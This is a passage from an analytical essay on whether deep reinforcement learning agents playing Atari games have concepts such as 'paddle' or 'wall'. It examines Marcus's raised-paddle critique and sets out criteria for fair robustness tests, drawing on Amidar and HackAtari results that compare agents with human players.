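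Buckner's replies do not address the raised paddle. He expressly sets aside the complaint that networks transfer poorly to radically different tasks, and moving the paddle up a few pixels does not make the task radically different. His discussion of training data is more relevant. He argues that an infant's ten minutes with a new toy might count as tens of thousands of training examples, because each viewpoint supplies a new one and the brain replays them during sleep. By that count, a person who tries the modified Breakout has already seen a vast number of objects stay the same while changing position. A3C had trained on only one game, with the paddle always in the same row, which fits Lange's point about limited training data.

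Buckner also distrusts words like "genuine" and "real" in these debates, because critics can redefine them whenever a machine meets the old standard. Marcus writes that the Atari system had not "genuinely" learned a robust concept of a wall, but evidence could prove him wrong, because his test is whether the agent copes with minor changes.

### Competence and performance

An agent might have a concept and still play badly. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) applies a distinction from linguistics to such cases. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. For example, fluent English speakers sometimes say "swimmed" even though they know the right form.

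Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that things fall. They may just have poor control of their hands, so psychologists devised a test that doesn't depend on hand control. They showed infants puppet shows in which objects rested on a surface or floated in mid-air, and the infants stared longer at the floating ones. The infants had expected the objects to fall, but their everyday behaviour hadn't shown it.

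Removing an obstacle can also confirm that a competence is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but not the grammar, which made it more reasonable to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

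Firestone's example of a deep failure in machines concerns the relation "same or different". Nine convolutional networks trained on simple drawings all stayed at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network did not get significantly above chance after a million. Firestone found no superficial obstacle that could explain the gap, since the task had only two possible answers and the images were plain.

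An unfamiliar image is one obstacle that might make a Breakout agent fail even if it has the concept of a paddle. This explanation is weak if the network no longer detects the paddle, because much of the purpose of the concept is to recognise a paddle in unfamiliar positions. It would be stronger if the network still detected the paddle but another part of it responded badly to the new image.

The other is a motor habit, where the agent may represent the paddle correctly while old links between screens and joystick movements still control its actions. Millière and Rathkopf describe a similar effect, "mechanistic interference", in networks that learn modular addition (adding numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock). Such a network can develop a general method for the task and still get new sums wrong, because memorised answers interfere until further training removes them.

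Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, a definition that doesn't refer to knowledge. An obstacle is "auxiliary" if it is independent of the capacity in question. Whether steering is auxiliary in Breakout depends on the account of concepts. If having the concept of a paddle includes being able to use one, an agent that can't steer from a new height lacks part of the concept, but if it requires only the right internal state, bad steering is auxiliary. Two researchers could therefore agree on all of the agent's behavior and internal states and still disagree about whether it has the concept. Buckner warns that people can construe a competence in different ways, so that a difference in values is mistaken for a factual one.

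The distinction could excuse any failure. To prevent this, anyone who blames a failure on an obstacle should specify the obstacle, remove it and test whether performance recovers. The Vicarious team did something like this when it gave A3C labels for the objects. The labels closed only part of the performance gap between A3C and Schema Networks.

### Four hard cases

A tennis player wearing prism goggles that shift everything she sees to one side swings at where the ball appears to be and misses. She still has the concept of a ball, because she can point to it, talk about it and say that she missed it. All three accounts can allow for this, though the ability account must consider what she can do besides hit the ball. An Atari agent can't provide this other evidence because the joystick is its only output.

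Her misses also have a pattern, since they are all off in the same direction. A Breakout agent with an intact concept and an old steering habit should show a pattern too. Suppose it still aims for the point where the ball would have reached the paddle's old height. If the ball falls at 45 degrees and the paddle is four pixels higher, the aim will be off by four pixels sideways. A reasonably wide paddle would still hit many of those balls, so the habit would cost the agent some points but probably would not ruin its game. A researcher could check for the habit by recording where the misses fall, which an average score doesn't show.

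A player who switches to a longer racket mistimes her first few shots, then adjusts. She recovers quickly partly because her concept of a racket was sound all along. A zero-shot test measures only the equivalent of her first few shots. The speed of recovery is separate evidence, and the Progressive Network's slow adjustment to the middle wall suggests that deep RL did poorly by that measure too.

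A lookup table raises the reverse problem of success without a concept. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that holds a conversation by looking up a stored reply to everything said so far. A table for Breakout could similarly pass every test that researchers plan to run by listing the correct joystick movement for every screen in those tests. On the recombination account it has no concept of a paddle, because its entries share no reusable parts, and on the internal-state account nothing in it stands for a paddle. To deny it the concept, the ability account has to appeal to cases outside the tests. Millière and Rathkopf use this reasoning to argue that a table of memorised sums is not competent at addition, because it can't handle new sums.

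This objection would not apply to a table that covered every possible input, but nobody could build one. DQN's input is four small images in 256 shades of grey, which allows about $10^{68{,}000}$ different inputs. Any real table therefore has gaps, and unannounced tests will tend to reveal them. DQN itself is not such a table, since it handled arrangements of bricks and timings that it had not encountered before. The "specific contingencies" that Marcus says it learned must at least be broad enough to cover many similar screens.

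The last case is an agent that copes with a wall in a new place but not with a wall in a new colour. It seems to have a concept, but not quite the concept of a wall. If every wall in training was grey, "wall" and "grey thing that the ball bounces off" picked out the same objects, so the reward did not favour either concept. On the recombination account, the agent can combine its wall concept with new positions but not with new colours. On the internal-state account, it has a state that stands for something narrower than a wall.

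Experiments with image classifiers show that such a preference can come from training. When shown a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture, many networks labelled it an elephant. Firestone cites an experiment in which researchers retrained networks on images whose texture no longer indicated the category, and the networks began to classify by shape. They had been able to use shape, but their earlier training had never required it. A person might also hesitate over a recoloured wall, since colour often carries meaning in video games, but would probably test the wall by bouncing a ball off it.

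### Degrees of possession, and what one failure proves

If an agent must either have the concept of a wall or lack it, it is hard to say which is true of an agent that handles new positions but not new colours. In *Metaphysics of concepts*, Bulov treats a concept as one ability that manages a set of subordinate abilities, and argues that this helps to explain how a concept can be partly possessed. On this view, an agent could have some of the subordinate abilities and lack others.

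Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, propose a measure. Let $T(c)$ be the total information needed to specify a concept $c$, and $R(c)$ the information that a learner must still extract from its surroundings before it can represent $c$. Then

$$\text{degree of possession of } c = T(c) - R(c)$$

They illustrate this with word processors and the text of *The Hobbit*, which takes about 587,000 bits to specify. An ordinary word processor possesses almost none of the text, because someone has to type it all in. A program with one unlabelled button for each of the 19 chapters possesses nearly all of it. The user has to supply only the order of the chapters, which takes $\log_2 19! \approx 57$ bits. A program with a button for each of the 4,850 sentences falls in between. (Rule and Piantadosi put the missing information at 36,316 bits, or 6% of the text, but they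 seem to have used natural logarithms here. In bits it is about 52,400, or 9%.)

A learner can have a negative degree of possession of a concept when what it already knows makes that concept harder to acquire. Rule and Piantadosi suggest that everyday ideas of space and time may make relativity harder for people to learn.

In Breakout, $R(c)$ corresponds to what an agent still has to learn before it can play with the raised paddle. A researcher could compare how much further training the agent needs with how much a new agent needs to learn the modified game from scratch. If the trained agent needs a tenth as much, much of its earlier learning carried over. If it needs more than the new agent, its earlier learning is interfering. Frames of play are only a rough proxy for bits, because an agent may extract little information from each frame, but this comparison is more informative than a pass-or-fail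 test.

Even if possession were all-or-nothing, one failure would rarely settle the matter. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an agent has the concept ($C$) after a failure ($F$) are

$$\frac{P(C \mid F)}{P(\neg C \mid F)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\neg C)} \times \frac{P(F \mid C)}{P(F \mid \neg C)}$$

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an agent is as likely to have the concept as not, and agents without it fail 90% of the time. If agents with the concept fail 30% of the time for other reasons, such as bad steering, one failure lowers the probability that the agent has the concept from 50% to 25%. If they fail only 5% of the time, it drops to about 5%. Controls matter so much because they help rule out those other reasons. The Schema Networks' success with the raised paddle was one control, though it doesn't rule out a problem specific to A3C, such as a steering habit.

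Marcus's weaker conclusion, that the agent had no *robust* concept of a paddle, is fairly well supported on all three accounts, provided that A3C had learned the original game. His stronger conclusion, that it is misleading to credit such agents with the concept at all, does not follow if an agent can have a concept to some degree, because the concept may work over a limited range.

Mapping that range takes many tests that vary different things. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, developed a statistical method to do this. They model how the features of each task interact with an agent's capabilities to produce its score, then infer a profile of the agent's capabilities from many scores. They applied the method to 68 entrants in the AnimalAI Olympics, a contest based on tests of animal cognition, and to 30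 artificial agents in tests for object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. A similar study of Breakout could separately vary the paddle's height, its colour and the ball's speed to estimate how well an agent detects the paddle apart from how well it steers.

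## What makes a change minor and a test of robustness fair

Marcus's first premise is about *minor* changes, but a change can be minor in one respect and drastic in another. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) encountered this problem in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* when testing an agent that controls a simulated robot arm. The agent sees only 64-by-64-pixel images and has to push an object across a table to within five centimetres of a target. After training the agent, the researchers changed one thing at a time and ran 100 trials in each setting.

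| Setting | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 78% ± 5 |
| Object red instead of black | 73% ± 10 |
| Arm starts closer to the camera | 87% ± 6 |
| Table yellow instead of white | 0% ± 0 |

The red object and the moved arm had no effect clearly distinguishable from chance in 100 trials, but the yellow table made the agent useless. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that this is because the table fills so much of the image. The failure could also come from the goal, which the agent receives as an image too. If the table was still white in that image, the agent's view could never match it, but the description of the test doesn't specify the table's color there.

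A person doing the same job would barely notice the colour of the table.

### Which part of the game changes

Most of the examples below come from HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variants of 33 Atari games. Blüml and colleagues made them by overwriting values in a game's memory while it runs. The changes fall into five kinds:

- **Image:** every car in Freeway turns black. The states, rules and rewards stay the same, and only the way the program draws them differs.
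- **Layout:** Ms. Pac-Man gets a different maze, or the shields in Space Invaders sit three pixels further right.
- **Dynamics:** a downward force acts on the ball in Breakout, which changes the transition probabilities $p$.
- **Reward:** some bricks in Breakout cost a point, which changes $r$.
- **Other players:** the opponent in Pong stands still after returning the ball. Formally this also changes $p$, because the opponent is part of the agent's environment, but the ball and the agent's own paddle work as before.

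These kinds of change require different things of the agent. If only the appearance changes, the agent just has to recognise what it already knows. If the layout changes, it has to use familiar objects in a new arrangement. If the dynamics change, even an agent with perfect concepts of ball and paddle may miss at first, like the tennis player with the longer racket.

Some reward changes are impossible to handle without further training. DQN's network receives images but no rewards, so it can't detect that hitting a brick now loses a point unless something on the screen indicates this. The Breakout variant with half negative bricks was fair in this respect because the agents had already trained on a game in which certain colours carried a penalty.

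Some variants combine several kinds of change. The Freeway variant that stops all the cars also repositions some of them, and a Bank Heist variant replaces two banks with police cars and changes the reward for a robbery. If an agent's score falls on one of these variants, nobody can tell which change caused the drop.

In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rebuilt more than 45 Atari games from scratch so that researchers can edit the rules directly. They warn that some modifications change the objective, difficulty or best policy so much that comparison with the original becomes ambiguous. They therefore want benchmark results to distinguish changes to the image, dynamics and reward, and to separate simplifications from harder variants.

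### Four measures of "minor"

We could measure the size of a change by how many pixels it alters, how much of the game's state it alters, how much harder it makes the game for people, or how far it shifts the best policy. A change is often small by one of these measures and large by another.

A good example comes from Amidar, a game in which the player moves along a grid and scores the first time they cross each segment, while five enemies patrol. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) started a trained agent with one of the 88 segments already filled in. This put the agent slightly closer to finishing the level, but it collected only about a tenth of its usual reward.

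The table compares this change with four others. The entries are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Change | Pixels | Game state | Difficulty for people | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow table | Many | Same | Same | Same |
| Breakout paddle slightly higher | Few | One height | About the same | Slightly earlier timing |
| Half the bricks cost a point | Some | Same, except for scoring | Higher | Aim at one half |
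| Freeway cars stopped | Few | All speeds zero | Lower | No waiting for gaps |
| One Amidar segment filled | Few | 1 of 88 segments | Slightly lower | Almost the same |

The best policy may look like the most principled measure, since an agent should only keep doing what it did before if that still works. We can put a number on it by having the best policy for the old game, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, play the new one. The return it loses compared with the best possible play is

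$$V^{*}_{\text{new}}(s_0) - V^{\text{new}}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}(s_0)$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state. For the half negative bricks this loss is large, because a policy that aims at every brick now throws points away.

For the raised paddle, however, the loss depends on how we describe the old policy. A rule about objects, such as "move the paddle under the ball", still applies unchanged, but a mapping from screens to joystick movements doesn't cover the raised paddle, because no such screen occurs in the old game. Calling the best policy unchanged therefore assumes that we describe the game in terms of objects. Marcus can accept this assumption, since he wants to know whether the agent learned the game in those terms, but the agent's defenders don't have to, so "minor" is not a neutral description of the change.

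Differences that people would hardly notice can affect an agent's performance. Delfosse and colleagues built their remakes to look and play like the original games, but they state, without giving figures, that small implementation details prevent trained agents from transferring directly between independently written versions.

### Reachable and unreachable states

Witty and colleagues classify test situations by whether the agent could have met them during training. They divide the states of a game into three sets, using a small probability $\alpha$ as the threshold:

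- **On-policy states**, $S_{\text{on}}$, are those the agent encounters with probability above $\alpha$ when it follows its own policy from the start of the game.
- **Off-policy states**, $S_{\text{off}}$, are those that some other policy would encounter with probability above $\alpha$, but the agent's own policy would not.
- **Unreachable states**, $S_{\text{unreachable}}$, are those that the rules of the game cover but that no policy reaches from the start with probability above $\alpha$.

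An agent has high *repetition* performance if two conditions hold for every state in $S_{\text{on}}$:

$$\lvert \hat{V}(s) - V_\pi(s)\rvert < \delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad V^*(s) - V_\pi(s) < \beta$$

Here $\hat{V}(s)$ is the agent's estimate of the state's value, $V_\pi(s)$ is its actual expected return, and $V^*(s)$ is the return under the best policy. The thresholds $\delta$ and $\beta$ are small, so the agent must predict its own return accurately and play almost as well as possible.

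High *interpolation* performance requires the same of every action $a$ in every state in $S_{\text{off}}$:

$$\lvert \hat{Q}(s,a) - Q_\pi(s,a)\rvert < \delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad Q^*(s,a) - Q_\pi(s,a) < \beta$$

(The hat again marks the agent's estimate, not the older copy of the network in DQN.) High *extrapolation* performance means these last two conditions hold for every action in every state in $S_{\text{unreachable}}$.

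Witty and colleagues illustrate the three sets with a gridworld, a small board of cells. The agent always starts in the same cell on the left edge. Each move takes it one column to the right, straight ahead or diagonally up or down, and it earns a reward of 1 at the goal. After $x$ moves it can be at most $x$ rows above or below its starting row, so the upper left corner is unreachable, though an agent placed there could still reach the goal. The cells on the trained agent's usual path are on-policy, and the other cells it could reach are off-policy.

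Now suppose that this agent stores its values in a table with a separate entry for every cell and action. If it explores enough, it visits every reachable cell and learns the correct values there, so its repetition and interpolation performance are high. But its entries for the upper left corner keep their initial values. Most observers would say that such an agent does not generalise, and of the three definitions, only extrapolation matches that judgement.

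The usual Atari test, in which an agent plays the game it trained on, measures how well the agent repeats what it learned. Testers can push the agent into off-policy states by using sticky actions, by making it take 10 or 20 random actions, or by having it take over a game from a person or a different agent. But the agent may have visited those states while exploring, and an outsider without the training records can't check. Unreachable states avoid this problem because the agent can't have visited them during training.

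Unreachable states can combine familiar parts. Amidar's enemies follow a fixed timetable, so starting the player on a different tile puts the game in an unreachable state, even if the agent has often seen that tile and those enemy positions separately. This tests whether the agent can recombine what it has seen. Marcus uses "extrapolation" differently, to mean going beyond the range of the training examples, such as by placing a paddle at a height where it never appeared in training.

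Raising the paddle in Breakout could count as a test of either transfer or extrapolation. Witty and colleagues say that changes to the transition function are better described as transfer learning than as extrapolation. The paddle's height never varies in the normal game, so we could treat it as one of the rules, and raising it would then test transfer. If we instead treat the height as part of the state, raising the paddle creates an unreachable state, and the same test measures extrapolation.

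A more useful difference between the two tests is whether the agent can return to familiar situations. An Amidar agent that starts on an unusual tile can do so, but in Breakout the paddle stays high for the whole game, so the agent never sees a screen like those it trained on.

### What an intervention leaves alone

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* classifies interventions by what they preserve. A *distortion* changes the pixels but not the game state or the concepts a person would use to describe the scene. Noise too faint for people to see is the standard example. A *semantics-preserving* intervention changes the pixels and the game state but keeps the concepts under study, for example by mirroring the scene across a line of symmetry. A *fat-hand* intervention changes those concepts as well, usually by accident. The term comes from research on causality and suggests a clumsy experimenter who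 moves more than they intended.

The last two classes depend on which concept is under study. Raising the paddle preserves the concept of a paddle, because the object looks the same and still deflects the ball. But it also shortens the distance to the bricks, so the same change would be fat-handed in a study of how the agent times its movements.

This classification also shows why it matters how researchers make a change. Normally the game program draws each image from the current state. If a researcher edits the state, the program draws an image that belongs to a working game. If the researcher instead cuts the paddle out of the finished image and pastes it higher up, the ball will bounce off the empty spot where the paddle used to be. Such an image may correspond to no state at all, so the network's response to it may mean very little.

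Recolouring fits the scheme less well. The yellow table counts as a distortion, like invisible noise, because it changes only pixels. But anyone can see the change, and a robot may well encounter a yellow table.

### Simplifications

An agent's score may fall after a change because the new game is harder. To rule this out, Blüml and colleagues use simplifications, which they define as changes after which people score at least as well as before. In Freeway, for example, the player guides a chicken across a busy road, and one variant stops all the cars.

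If the new game requires no skill that the original didn't, and the agent has mastered the skills that the original was supposed to teach, its score should not fall. If it does fall, one of these two assumptions is false. The human scores support the first, so the agent probably hasn't mastered those skills. A lower score on a harder variant wouldn't justify this conclusion, because an agent could have every skill the original requires and lack only the extra one.

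The human scores therefore have to be good evidence, but the study's design somewhat favours the variants. Each participant practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and only then played the variant for 15. They were not experts, so some were probably still improving. Fatigue would have the opposite effect, and Blüml and colleagues consider it as a possible reason for the lower scores in Ms. Pac-Man. A control group that played the original game twice would have shown how much practice and fatigue contributed.

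The sample instruction page in the paper also tells the player that all cars are stopped. No agent received such a hint, though the participants, too, were supposed to identify the modification themselves. None of this matters much when the cars are stopped, but it could matter for a change that leaves the difficulty about the same.

A deeper objection follows from Buckner's point about how many training examples people have already had. A variant can be easy for people because of what they knew beforehand. Someone who raises this objection concedes much of what Marcus says about the trained agent, but blames the agent's narrow experience rather than deep RL itself.

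Researchers can use an agent trained on the modified game as the reference instead of people. Witty and colleagues trained new agents on five Amidar variants and compared each agent's reward with what the standard agent earned in the standard game. The new agents reached 94% with an extra line segment, 90% with random starting positions, 77% with some segments already filled and 74% with one enemy shifted along its path, so the training method could clearly learn to play these variants.

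However, the new agent reached only 14% when one to four enemies were removed. Fewer enemies should make the game safer, so this agent probably learned badly. A retrained agent's low score therefore doesn't show that the game is hard, although a high score does rule out difficulty as the explanation for a failure.

### Measuring the change in performance

A raw score can mislead because a modified game may hand out points more or less freely. A random player averages 1,534 points in River Raid but only 520 in a variant that restricts shooting, for example. Blüml and colleagues and, a year later, Delfosse and colleagues correct for this with the same formula for performance change:

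$$\text{PC} = \frac{(M_{\text{mod}} - R_{\text{mod}}) - (M_{\text{orig}} - R_{\text{orig}})}{\lvert M_{\text{orig}} - R_{\text{orig}}\rvert}$$

$M$ is the player's score and $R$ is the score of random play, each in the modified or the original game. A value of 0 means the player's margin over random play stayed the same, and −100% means the player does no better than random play in the modified game. A player who does worse than random there gets a value below −100%.

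Here is an example with invented numbers. Random play earns 10 points in the original game and 140 in the modified one.

| Player | Original | Modified | Change in raw score | Performance change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 810 | 340 | −58% | (200 − 800) / 800 = −75% |
| Person | 60 | 210 | +250% | (70 − 50) / 50 = +40% |

The raw scores make the agent's loss look smaller than it is and the person's gain look much larger. The performance change compares each player only with itself, so it does not show that the agent still outscores the person in the modified game. Delfosse and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report the base performance and the modified score alongside the performance change.

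The formula subtracts a random player's score but doesn't adjust for a change in how many points each success is worth. A random player averages 219 points in Asterix but 2,063 in a variant that replaces Asterix with Obelix, presumably because the objects are worth more. If each object is worth about nine times as much, a strong agent could collect only a fifth as many as before and still show a positive performance change.

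The result also depends on an accurate random baseline. For standard Bowling, Blüml and colleagues list 63 points for random play, but the earlier study they cite for comparison lists 23. The number 63, with the same confidence interval, also appears in their paper as a trained agent's score on a Bowling variant, so it looks like a copying error. DQN's score of 34 is better than random play only if the baseline is 23. If an agent barely beats random play in the original game, the denominator is close to zero and small differences in score produce very large percentages.

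Witty and colleagues add a measure that depends less on difficulty, the value estimate error $\hat{V}(s) - V_\pi(s)$, which is the return an agent predicts from a state minus the expected return under its policy. If a Breakout agent is in a position where nobody could score, its score of zero is no evidence against it, but if it predicts 20 points, it has misjudged the position. This measure only works for agents that estimate values, and it can miss bad play, because an agent can play badly and still predict its own results perfectly.

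### A checklist

The table lists six conditions for a fair test and what follows if a test meets or misses each one.

| Condition | If the test meets it | If the test misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Known base performance, well above random | A low score after the change is a real drop | The agent may never have learned the game |
| Same goal | A drop means worse play at the task it learned | The agent may still be pursuing the old goal competently |
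| Enough information in the input | A failure comes from how the agent uses its input | No agent could have responded, so a failure is no evidence |
| People or a retrained agent do well | Difficulty does not explain a failure | A failure may reflect difficulty, though success is still informative |
| Several training runs | The result applies to the training method | The result applies to one trained network |
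| Changes fixed in advance | The failure rate is an estimate for that set of changes | Failures show only that some changes break the agent |

The 2017 Breakout experiment misses the first condition, since its base score for A3C is unknown.

Researchers can easily misjudge whether the input contains enough information. HackAtari includes a version of Freeway with invisible cars, which no agent can see to dodge. Less obviously, the standard Atari agents receive small grey images, so two colours that look different to a person can become the same shade. A recoloured ball might then vanish against its background. The new colour can also turn into the old shade of grey, in which case the agent passes because its input hasn't changed. A one-pixel sideways shift of the shields in Space Invaders shrinks to about half a pixel when the program reduces the screen from 160 pixels wide to 84. Researchers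 should therefore inspect the processed images that the network receives.

A conclusion about a training method requires several separately trained agents, because networks trained in the same way may learn different things. Thirty games with one network give a good estimate only of how that network plays. Blüml and colleagues describe their three seeds (the numbers that start a random process) as evaluation seeds in one place and as belonging to separately trained agents in another, so it is unclear whether their results support a conclusion about the method. Eysenbach and colleagues tested a single trained agent, so another might have coped with the yellow table.

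Choosing the changes in advance prevents researchers from keeping only those that make agents do worse. Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 variants for their human study partly because most agents did worse on them. This selection is sensible for testing whether difficulty explains known failures, but it can't show how often agents fail on simplifications in general. Changes found by searching for the worst case are an even worse basis for estimating how often agents fail.

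It also helps to write down the hypothesis before the test. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* recommends naming the concept, the representation the agent has supposedly learned and the behaviour that should result. For the raised paddle, the hypothesis might be that the agent represents the paddle's position relative to the ball, and so moves the paddle to where the ball will come down, whatever the paddle's height. A researcher can check this by recording the paddle's movements, even if the agent's score falls for some other reason.

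If a test meets all six conditions and the agents still fail, what they learned doesn't extend to that change, whether they failed to recognise the objects or to act on them correctly. If they pass, they are robust to that particular change, but there may be several explanations for their success. The robot agent's success with the red object is equally consistent with recognising the object by its shape and with pushing whatever stands out against a white table. Only the second strategy would fail when the table turns yellow.

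## Agents and people on modified Atari games

The earliest tests to meet most of these conditions used Amidar. Witty and colleagues wrote their own version of the game, Intervenidar, which lets a researcher rearrange the board before play begins. They trained a refined DQN on the standard board until its reward levelled off, after about 50 million actions, and then made five kinds of change:

- fill in one to four line segments that don't touch each other
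- start the player on a random tile, at least one tile away from any enemy
- shift one enemy by 1 to 20 steps along its path
- remove one to four enemies
- add one vertical line segment

They also tested the agent in off-policy states, which it could have reached in the normal game.

### Amidar: what a single filled segment did

Filled segments and random starting tiles hurt the agent's performance most. In these games it mostly stood still, and it often lost without completing any segments. It performed better when it took over a normal game in progress.

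The tenfold loss from one filled segment is surprising because a program that blindly repeated the agent's usual joystick movements, as the Brute did, would have lost little more than the points for that segment. Nothing in Intervenidar is random, so the program would have followed the usual route. The agent did far worse because it responds to the screen, and it responded badly when one line of the screen changed.

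Two measurements suggest why the agent did worse on modified boards. On the standard board, its value estimates had small errors and were too low about as often as too high. In every other condition it overestimated, predicting the return of a normal game when the game actually ended early. Witty and colleagues also compared the activity of the network's last hidden layer in modified games with its activity during training. The boards on which the agent did worst produced activity far from anything in training. The network represented these boards as unfamiliar, even though a person would call them nearly identical to the standard one.

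An agent that began each training game with 50 random actions scored almost twice as much as the standard agent in all five kinds of modified game. Halving the fully connected layers also helped, while training for longer slightly reduced performance on modified boards. These results fit the idea that part of the problem was too little variety in training, since an agent sees very few situations in a deterministic game with a fixed start. This lack of variety also limits what the Amidar results can show about deep RL in general. The experiment covers one game and one family of algorithms, without sticky actions, and the paper reports no repeated training runs.

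### HackAtari: six algorithms on 17 games

HackAtari extended the test to many games and added sticky actions. The code of the original games is proprietary, so Blüml and colleagues change the console's memory instead. To make the opponent in Pong lazy, for example, they found the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever this value shows that the ball is moving toward the agent, the program overwrites the opponent's position with its previous one, so the opponent stays still.

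They tested DQN and three of its descendants (C51, M-DQN and i-DQN), along with PPO and IMPALA. Most of the trained agents came from public collections, and the team trained only the PPO agents. Each agent played 30 games of every version with its weights frozen. The paper's text gives the number of variants as 30, but a figure caption gives 32, and the appendix lists 32.

The table gives scores in the original game and in the variant for eight of the 15 games that people also played.

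| Game and change | People | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 18 → 36 | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Frostbite: ice floes aligned and still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Seaquest: no enemies | 2,626 → 12,192 | 5,916 → 268 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 |
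| Boxing: player coloured red | −3 → −1 | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Space Invaders: shields 3 pixels right | 238 → 287 | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |
| Star Gunner: mountains removed | 2,436 → 2,937 | 59,269 → 50,838 | 29,288 → 15,781 | 166,881 → 171,169 |

Many of these drops left agents performing at or near the level of random play. IMPALA held up best, but it still lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games.

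The failures don't all have the same cause. In Kangaroo and Seaquest, the change removes things the agents had been scoring from. Blüml and colleagues note that Kangaroo agents put fighting enemies ahead of rescuing the child, which is the point of the game. With the monkeys gone, an agent may perceive the screen correctly but have no chance to do what it learned. Such an agent has failed to learn the intended task, but its failure is little evidence of whether it has a concept of a monkey.

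One River Raid variant changes only the game's colours, which makes it a purer test of perception. The five algorithms with results scored between 11,251 and 17,421 points in the original game but between 234 and 721 in the recoloured one, less than the 1,476 a random player averages there.

Shifting the shields in Space Invaders hurts some algorithms much more than others, so DQN's failure on this test does not show that deep RL in general fails it. After a one-pixel shift, DQN's score fell from 4,173 to 1,314 and M-DQN's from 6,183 to 2,863, while IMPALA lost less than a tenth of its score and PPO lost nothing. After a three-pixel shift, DQN and M-DQN had lost about nine-tenths of their margin over random play, and PPO had lost about a fifth.

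Freeway is the most puzzling case. HackAtari has two versions of the game in which all the cars stand still, and they differ in where the cars stop.

| Freeway version | DQN | C51 | PPO | IMPALA | i-DQN | M-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27 | 32 | 31 | 33 | 33 | 34 |
| Cars stopped | 0 | 0 | 8 | 35 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Cars stopped ("edge" version) | 6 | 34 | 39 | 11 | 0 | 40 |

M-DQN almost never got across in one version and beat its original score in the other, while IMPALA did the reverse. From the first version alone, we would conclude that IMPALA understands stopped cars and M-DQN doesn't, and the second would lead us to the opposite conclusion. Neither agent seems to have learned anything as general as "a car that isn't moving can't hit me", though each did well in one version with stopped cars. Given these results, I would not want to base a claim about concepts on any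 single variant, including the famous offset paddle.

### A selected set of games, and what "superhuman" means here

The 15 games in the human study make the agents look worse than the full list does, because the team chose variants on which most agents lost performance. Calculations from the published scores show that IMPALA lost more than half its performance on 10 of those 15 variants but on only 6 of the other 17. DQN lost more than half on 14 of the 15 and 9 of the 17. Some of the other variants raised the agents' scores. When the flying enemies in Star Gunner stand still, DQN's score rises from 59,269 to 235,031 and IMPALA's from 166,881 to 878,106. Agents can therefore benefit from a simplification, but not reliably.

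Blüml and colleagues also report that IMPALA's average stayed superhuman on the variants. They compare it with a professional tester's scores on the original games, since no professional played the variants. The average leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the results, so it can stay high even when scores fall sharply in many games.

Comparing IMPALA with the study's own participants is more direct. It outscored them on 12 of the 15 original games but on only 5 of the variants, although three of its ten losses were close. The participants were not experts and had played for less than an hour.

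It is unclear why IMPALA did best. The paper first credits its larger network, arguing that architecture mattered more than algorithm. Later it credits IMPALA's way of gathering experience and updating the policy. The main text says that every other agent used DQN's simpler network, but the appendix says that PPO used an IMPALA-style one. If the appendix is right, the network can't fully explain IMPALA's lead, because PPO did much worse.

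### What the people did

According to the appendix, 160 people completed the study, and 128 remained after the team excluded those who had stopped playing, missed a phase or had technical trouble. The main text gives 128 in one place and 134 in another. Either way, only about eight or nine people played each game, so the averages are imprecise. In the original Frostbite, for example, people averaged 1,373 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 167 to 2,834.

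People's performance rose on 13 of the 15 games. The performance-change formula gives gains of 99% in Freeway, 479% in Frostbite and 32% in Breakout with a red paddle and ball. Performance fell by 5% in Bank Heist with the extra police cars and by 37% in the new Ms. Pac-Man maze. Neither variant is a simplification by the paper's definition. The agents' performance fell more than people's in Ms. Pac-Man, by between 67% and 98%.

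People scored worse than random play in both versions of Boxing, so their 53% gain means very little. They averaged −2.75 in the original, where random play earns 1.50, and −0.93 in the variant, where it earns 1.06. The agents' scores did fall from above 90 to about zero, but the human scores can't show that the red boxer is easy to play.

The people were beginners with a lot of room to improve, while many of the agents were already close to the best possible score. This difference was extreme in Boxing. An agent stopped early in training, when it played about as well as the participants, would be a better comparison. The Amidar results suggest that such an agent's score might drop slightly less, but the gap between agents and people would still be large.

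### People could learn and the agents could not

The participants played each variant for 15 minutes and could learn throughout. The agents' weights were frozen, so they could not learn from one game to the next. The study therefore compares the agents' zero-shot performance with human performance that may reflect practice on the variant.

The scoring widens this difference. For each participant, Blüml and colleagues average only the middle half of the games by score. A game of Freeway lasts two minutes and 16 seconds, which leaves time for about six games, and the average excludes the worst one. If that was the participant's first game, when the stopped cars were still unexpected, the published average leaves out the game that a zero-shot test should measure. The team logged every session, so the scores from first games should exist.

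This hardly matters for stopped cars, since anyone can see within seconds that the road is safe. It matters more for Frostbite or River Raid, where people may have spent several games finding a better strategy.

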